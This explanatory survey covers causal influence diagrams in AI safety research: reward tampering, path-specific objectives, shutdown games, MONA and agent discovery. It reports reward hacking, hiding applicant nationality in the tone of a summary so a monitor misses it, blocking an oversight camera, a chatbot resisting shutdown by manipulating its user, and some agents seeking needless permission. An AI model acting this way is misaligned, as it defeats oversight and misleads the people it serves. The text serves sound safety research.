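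An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and the reward function counts them as real. Having the agent judge plans by its current reward function does not help, since that function would count the pictures too. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward function should instead score the agent's beliefs about the world. This could help because an agent that has taped a picture to its camera can still keep track of where the real diamonds are. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may get more reward by entering a belief state that the function scores incorrectly.

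### Path-specific objectives

In the reward tampering example, there is a correct reward function for the user to restore. For a person's political opinions, designers may not be able to say what a good outcome would be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it has two properties:

- It is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it.
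- It is *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

A variable can be subtle even if everyone knows which values are good. For example, it may be illegal to reward a trading system for moving a market price, and a penalty for altering the reward function may be impossible to enforce because the altered function might not impose it.

Their solution is to have the agent maximize only the part of its effect on utility that does not pass through the delicate variables. For a single decision, the calculation is:

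1. Choose a default action, and assume some policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out what values the delicate variables would have after the default action.
3. For each available action, calculate the expected utility with the delicate variables set to those values and everything else responding to the action.
4. Choose the action with the highest result.

Step 3 uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the definition of an ICI, but the agent maximizes it. In this calculation, the agent's choice cannot change the values of the delicate variables, so there is no ICI on them.

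We can apply this to the earlier recommender, whose political posts pay off only with the half of users they polarize. If we treat the user's opinion as delicate, the expected clicks are:

| Posts | Ordinary objective | Default: apolitical posts | Default: political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Political | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The algorithm shows apolitical posts when those are the default, because it isn't rewarded for polarizing users. When political posts are the default, it shows those instead, because its reward is calculated as if users were already polarized. In both cases the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the user's opinion, so removing that incentive does not guarantee a good choice.

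Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy. If designers cannot simulate the effects of such a policy, they can estimate how the delicate variables would normally develop, or hold them at their present values. Beyond a single time step, designers need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate the effects.

### Not trying to change something

Unlike a path-specific objective, an *impact measure* penalizes an agent for changes, including changes to a delicate variable. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, summarize the difference as trying to avoid change (impact measures) versus not trying to cause it (path-specific objectives). A penalty for changing a user's opinions makes the agent's utility depend on those opinions, so the agent still has an incentive to control them.

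Farquhar and colleagues show the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable and is held at "on the path", the short route appears useless, so the agent takes the long one.

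If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. In one test, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push. The ordinary agent, which pushed the person on purpose, averaged −1 after the same penalty.

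The agent did not push the person in as a means to its goal, but it would not help the person out either. If we added a rescue action, an agent penalized for any change in the person's position might use it, but the path-specific agent would have no reason to.

### Harm without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended influence is also harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a variable that is both stable and manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

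Political opinions may not be so robust, since the posts a user finds most interesting might also radicalize her. In the earlier model, users clicked on political posts whatever their opinions, so there was no ICI on opinion. A path-specific objective would therefore change nothing, and the algorithm would still polarize everyone. Carey uses the broader term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps it gain utility or is only a side effect.

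Farquhar and colleagues showed how much a side effect can matter, using an existing simulation of content recommendation. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Training periodically replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, and the researchers changed the score used to rank them. One version calculated each recommender's score as if users still had their original preferences.

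Across 100 runs, all three versions of the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

Several earlier designs also remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function, but an agent could still damage it by accident. Some judge plans by the current reward function, which amounts to holding a delicate variable at its present value. Others predict the reward function under a safe policy, which amounts to taking the variable's default value from that policy.

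### Shutdown games

If an agent does cause harm, people may need to shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues described a *corrigible* agent in 2015 as one that tolerates or assists correction and does not try to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn part of this idea into a formal model, which Carey calls a *shutdown game*. It contains the route D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U:

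- D₁ is the agent's earlier behavior, which may influence the human.
- H is the human's instruction, where 0 is a request to shut down.
- D₂ is the agent's response.
- S is 0 if the agent, along with any other agents it has created, actually shuts down.
- U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

The agent may be maximizing something other than U. In the main example, a chatbot's objective is to keep people talking to it, though some users would be better off if it stopped.

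Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If we intervene to make the human request shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" marks an intervention.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, her expected utility would be higher with shutdown than without it. She may also request it at other times.
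- *Caution.* The human's expected utility would be at least 0 if the agent shut down.

If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least 0. In any situation she might observe where shutdown would be better for her, she requests it because she is vigilant, and the agent complies because it is obedient. In every other situation, she does at least as well as she would with shutdown, whatever she requests. Overall, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that her expected utility would be at least 0 if it did.

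The guarantee can fail if any condition is missing, as some invented numbers show:

| Missing condition | What the chatbot does | U if it keeps running | U if it shuts down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | opens a new window when the user tells it to stop | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Vigilance | manipulates her so that she does not ask it to stop | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Caution | makes itself indispensable | −1 | −5 | −1 |

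In the last row, the user is right not to request shutdown, because the chatbot has made shutdown even worse for her.

The guarantee does not rule out all manipulation. An agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the overall result is good enough, a vigilant human will let it continue.

### Doing without obedience

An agent could also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would need it to. Shutdown alignment does not require constant supervision, and together with caution it also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.

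However, shutdown alignment gives the human less control. The chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what she needs, then do the opposite of what she asks. It would still shut down when it should, so it would be shutdown aligned. But if the user's values changed so that she cared only about whether it obeyed her, her utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

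Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, the human does at least as well as with shutdown under every change in her values and behavior that leaves her vigilant. If either condition is missing, some such change makes her worse off than with shutdown.

### Methods for shutdown

A longstanding proposal, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. But the agent then plans as if no request will come, so it may create other agents that nobody can shut down.

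Under *causal indifference*, the agent prepares for both instructions. The agent maximizes the sum of its normal objective, calculated with H set to 1 by intervention, and a shutdown objective, calculated with H set to 0. This is a path-specific objective that ignores the effect of D₁ on H. The agent has a reason to stay able to shut down, but no reason to keep the human well informed.

An agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown request can still make the human less vigilant as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's example, manipulating the human increases the agent's reward for its normal task and may also stop her from requesting shutdown when she needs it. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her, and her expected utility is −1/4.

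Another method, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, has the agent maximize the human's utility while learning what she values from her behavior. This can make the agent follow instructions because they are evidence of what she wants. But if it starts with mistaken assumptions about how her instructions relate to her values, it may override the instructions that would have corrected it.

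Carey and Everitt propose imposing obedience, vigilance and caution directly as constraints on the agent's policy. If any policy satisfies them, the agent will choose one that does. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's utility function, and if designers had that, they could build an agent to maximize it. Designers may be able to approximate the constraints, for instance by having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or by favoring actions with small or reversible effects. Such methods may still not ensure vigilance with the certainty the theorem requires.

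### Limiting how far ahead training looks

More recent work uses the diagrams to change how developers train language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through behavior its designers would reject if they understood it. The paper focuses on multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

Ordinary RL trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. In its diagram, paths run from an action through every later state and reward, so the agent can have an ICI on all of them. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what follows. Later rewards are not utility nodes in the diagram for that action, so the agent has no ICI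 on them or on the later states. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval score, for example by misleading the overseer about the action.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary RL, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It received high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it received lower rewards but wrote better code.

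In another, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably but raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary.

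To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, which amounts to a but-for test. The score of the model trained with ordinary RL fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed and was about the best possible without using nationality.

The third experiment used a grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward, but the MONA agent did not.

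The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. In the diagram, this change adds a path from the summary through the later decision to the approval score.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It can also make an agent less capable, since an overseer may not approve of a good plan that nobody understands. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Even then, an agent could stumble on a multi-step hack if each step looked good by itself.

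## Whether a diagram describes a real AI system

Path-specific objectives, shutdown games and MONA all rely on diagrams drawn by hand. The modeler decides which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and where the arrows go, and a mistake in any of these can hide an incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a procedure that finds decisions and utilities by experiment. Even a correct diagram shows only what an optimal agent would gain, and a trained system may not be optimal.

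### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

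To represent this, the graph includes a *mechanism variable* for every ordinary variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes its value after the agent has settled on a policy, as in the active-route test. An intervention on a mechanism changes the ordinary variable's equation, and the agent knows about the change when it chooses its policy. In a repeated task, the experimenter can make the change in every trial so that the agent has time to learn about it.

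Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. D is 1 if the mouse heads right and 0 if it heads left. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position, X, matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese. The arrows are D → X → U.

If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter can change the mechanisms and see whether the mouse changes its policy:

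| Change | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Does the mouse switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| The ice sends the mouse the wrong way with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| Same ice, but the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Same cheese as in the first row, but the mouse always slides right | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |

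The mouse responds to the ice in the second row but not in the third, so it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. U has no effects, so the mouse's response to where the cheese is must come from U itself, which makes U a utility. In the last row, the mouse stops responding to the cheese once its choice has no effect, so it was adapting its choice for the sake of the consequences, which makes D a decision.

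The general procedure is:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and vary one to see whether the other responds. This gives all the arrows.
2. Find each case where the mechanism of V responds to the mechanism of W even when W has no effect on its children, but stops responding when V has no effect on *its* children.
3. Label V a decision and W a utility.

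Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. The second is more realistic in a software simulation than in the world. Another assumption rules out agents that share a utility. If a robot and a human both maximize the human's utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

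The labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes, as verdicts about actual causation do. If we left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the choice of mechanism variables is arbitrary too. The procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when the model has mechanism variables, but not in essentially the same causal model without them. The paper proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is instead.

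### The system or its training

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned through reinforcement learning usually stops changing when training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

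A CID of such a system describes what training rewards. If the consequences of the system's actions change after training, it may keep doing what training rewarded. Language models are a harder case because a user can describe the new consequences in a prompt, and the model may adapt at once, as GPT-4 did when told that an ambulance was on the way.

Thinking about mechanisms also exposed a problem with an earlier diagram. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram of this design has no path from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to utility, so it rules out an ICI on those opinions.

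But engineers would probably train the click predictor on data from past users. If posts changed people's opinions differently, these data would change, and so would the predictor and the policy that maximizes its predictions. The recommender therefore adapts to how its posts change opinions, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that it influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The diagram looks the same however the engineers obtained the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism except an agent's policy depends on another mechanism.

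Another mistake concerned *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2019 that it seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its utility. The graphical test then finds no ICI on the reward, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to get reward. The experimental procedure finds two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent tests do not apply. If we treat the actor and critic as one agent that maximizes reward, the test finds the ICI.

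### What a capable agent must have learned

Besides the decisions and utilities, a modeler needs to know how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned this if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which affects its utility directly but not through any other variable. A system that labels images is an example.
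- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent knows what has changed and responds optimally. The possible changes include fixing any variable at a value, changing its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, and choosing at random among such interventions.

In almost all models that meet these conditions, the agent's policies are enough to work out every arrow and probability among the variables upstream of its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much utility varies but not its average.

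The proof relies on finding the points where the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient will recover, and scores 1 if right and 0 otherwise. If all patients take a certain drug, 80% recover, and if none do, 60% recover. The agent predicts recovery in both cases, which shows only that both rates are above one half.

To find the first rate, we can tell the agent that with probability r everyone takes the drug, and that otherwise something prevents recovery. The probability of recovery is now 0.8r, so the agent switches to predicting no recovery when r falls below 0.625. An observer can calculate the rate from this switching point as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If we withhold the drug instead, the agent switches at about 0.83, which gives a rate of 0.6. The observer can therefore learn from the agent's predictions that the drug raises the recovery rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

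The theorem also has an approximate version, for agents whose expected utility is always within δ of the best possible. The errors in the recovered probabilities then grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss weak causal relations. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find good policies after such changes.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result by changing the agent's goals instead of its environment. Here the agent takes many actions and can see the full state of the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times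 the highest possible.

An observer can then use the agent's policy to estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, for example, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.02 for goals with 1,001 steps.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. For instance, one goal could be for an action to have a certain result at most k times in n attempts, and the other for it to have that result more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals gives a rough estimate of the result's probability. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without having learned any of these probabilities.

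Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

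The 2025 theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. If two variables change at the same step, you usually can't tell from the probabilities of moving between states which one affects the other. An agent can therefore pursue new goals without knowing the direction of the causal arrow between the two variables, but it may need to know it to adapt to a new environment. Drawing a CID also requires knowing the direction, because all the arrows in a CID have to be causal.

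Both theorems take the agent's goal as given, so a modeler can't use them to decide which utility node to draw. They also show only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent plans with this information. However, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, their method recovers that model, including its errors. This could help test for intention, since the definitions of intention depend on what the agent believes.

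### Do trained systems act on their incentives?

An instrumental control incentive depends on what optimal policies would do, but training can fail to produce an optimal policy. For example, the system may learn a different goal from the one in the diagram, as the CoinRun agents did when they headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. So even when a graphical test correctly rules out an incentive for an optimal agent, the trained system may behave as if it had one.

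The system may also never discover the best strategy. Suppose the content recommender gets 2 clicks for an apolitical post, 1 for a political post, and 4 for a political post once the user is polarized, which takes five political posts in a row. Polarizing her would get the most clicks in the long run. But if the system tries a political post at random one time in ten, the chance that any given five posts in a row are all political is 1 in 100,000. Almost every time it tries a political post, it will get 1 click instead of 2. It may therefore never learn to polarize her, although it has an incentive to do so.

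In recent experiments, some systems acted on such incentives and others mostly did not. In the 2025 MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the multi-step reward hacks that a diagram would have shown as a risk.

The language models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested in 2026 acted on their incentives much less often. Even when the official route was blocked, they usually obeyed an instruction not to take the shortcut. An optimal agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it whenever it worked. Perhaps the models failed to find or carry out the best plan, or perhaps training had also given them a goal of following instructions. We cannot tell which from the number of shortcuts alone, and the two explanations require different diagrams.

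A diagram of one task can also miss incentives from another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites evidence from production systems that models which learn to hack rewards in one environment later misbehave more broadly. A modeler would have to include the training environment where the hacking was rewarded to predict this.

One response is to keep the assumption of optimality but include the agent's limitations in the model. Benthall and Lujan do this with *structural causal decision processes*, in which a decision model repeats over time and a variable determines how much the agent discounts the future. Standard models of agents with incomplete information assume the agent forms rational beliefs from everything it has observed. In a structural causal decision process, forming a memory can be part of the model and can lower the agent's utility.

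Suppose an agent sees a coin flip and later receives a utility of 1 if it names the result correctly. Remembering the flip raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If remembering also lowers its utility by 0.6, the optimal agent forgets and guesses. It would look irrational in a model that left out this penalty. Benthall and Lujan designed the framework mainly for economics and computing systems, and illustrate it with problems about saving and investment. To apply it to a trained AI system, one would still have to identify the system's limitations.

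### Putting the diagram in the prompt

Diagrams can also serve as instructions. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, have a language model draw a CID of its own task and consult it before acting:

1. The model receives the user's request and a list of available actions, and builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. It labels each utility as a matter of helpfulness or safety. A program checks for errors such as cycles.
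2. The program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's prompt. The model identifies where it is in the diagram and considers the consequences of its next action.
3. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

This method uses the diagram only to organize the model's analysis of risks. It does not use structural equations or the graphical tests for incentives.

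Hahm and colleagues tested it on four language models from 2024. In tests on a simulated phone, GPT-4o refused 80% of risky tasks, about three times as many as with an earlier safety prompt. When it could not update its diagram, it refused only 37%. Many of these risks became apparent only during the task. In one case, the user asked the model to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turned out to be plans for a theft.

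In a second benchmark, with 4,050 cases of harmful code, the method also helped, but GPT-4o still carried out many of the attacks:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Refused | Harmful code succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 70% |
| Earlier safety prompt | 31% | 54% |
| Causal influence prompt | 47% | 42% |

The method also helped some models resist malicious instructions hidden in messages or social media posts. GPT-4o resisted 7 of 10 attacks, up from 1 with the earlier prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all 10, up from 7. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 0 to 1, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 3. The hidden instructions sometimes caused Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams, so an attacker can corrupt the diagram as well as the action.

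Each action cost about three times as much with the diagram. Some models also completed fewer harmless tasks on the phone, mainly because they asked for permission before reading the user's messages. The results show that the whole method made these models more cautious, but not how much the causal arrows contributed. One could test that by comparing the diagram with a list of risks that the model updates just as often.

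Su proposes giving agents new incentives, not describing the ones they already have. The proposal is for personal assistants that work for the same user over weeks or months. Software would give an assistant more computing time, memory or permissions when checks confirm that it has done well. Su argues that a reward counts as an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. An optimal agent will act the same way under two arrangements that give it the same options and payoffs. Promising a bonus in a prompt can therefore work only by changing what the model believes or through its sensitivity to wording.

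Su tested this in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Motivational wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy for allocating resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But this improvement does not show that the models worked harder to earn a reward, because extra resources can improve a model's results whatever its goals are.

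In a separate simulation, the full system reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 12%. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so it is still unknown whether real models would do the same.

### Carey's assessment

At the end of the 2024 thesis, Carey describes the main success of causal models of incentives as conceptual. Researchers had discussed reward tampering, manipulation of users and interference with training data as separate problems, and the concept of an ICI shows what they have in common. It also shows that several proposed solutions are path-specific objectives. Other researchers have since used SCIMs to study deception and unfairness.

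In a comment under Zac Kenton's Alignment Forum post about *Discovering Agents*, Everitt wrote that the work's primary value is "conceptual clarification" and that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist.

Carey also hoped for practical uses, and considers progress on them only a partial success. Few researchers have applied the concepts to machine learning systems, and the test of path-specific objectives on a recommender used a toy model. One reason is that designers often lack the causal knowledge they need. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, for example, they must know either how the system represents the manipulation or how users' preferences would develop without it. Data on users can be expensive, and most leading AI systems do not contain an explicit causal model that designers could consult. A redesigned system might also perform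 worse than the less safe original.

Carey gives two reasons to doubt that designers could avoid this problem by getting the causal model from the agent, as a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt seems to allow. Real systems cannot adapt to every change in their environment, so the theorem does not guarantee that they have a complete causal model. Even if a system has the knowledge, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it.

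The graphical tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is. For safety, how much a system influences users may matter more than whether it influences them at all. Measuring the strength of an ICI means comparing what happens under one decision with what would have happened under another in the same case. The theorem guarantees only that an agent knows the probabilities of outcomes under interventions, which may not be enough to make this comparison. Carey therefore thinks researchers will need either extra assumptions about independence or new definitions of incentives that are easier to test.

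Carey also recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first then looking for applications. Suppose we want AI systems to explain their decisions. A response incentive can show which observations would affect an optimal agent's decision, but not how much each one matters or whether the system can explain its reasons.
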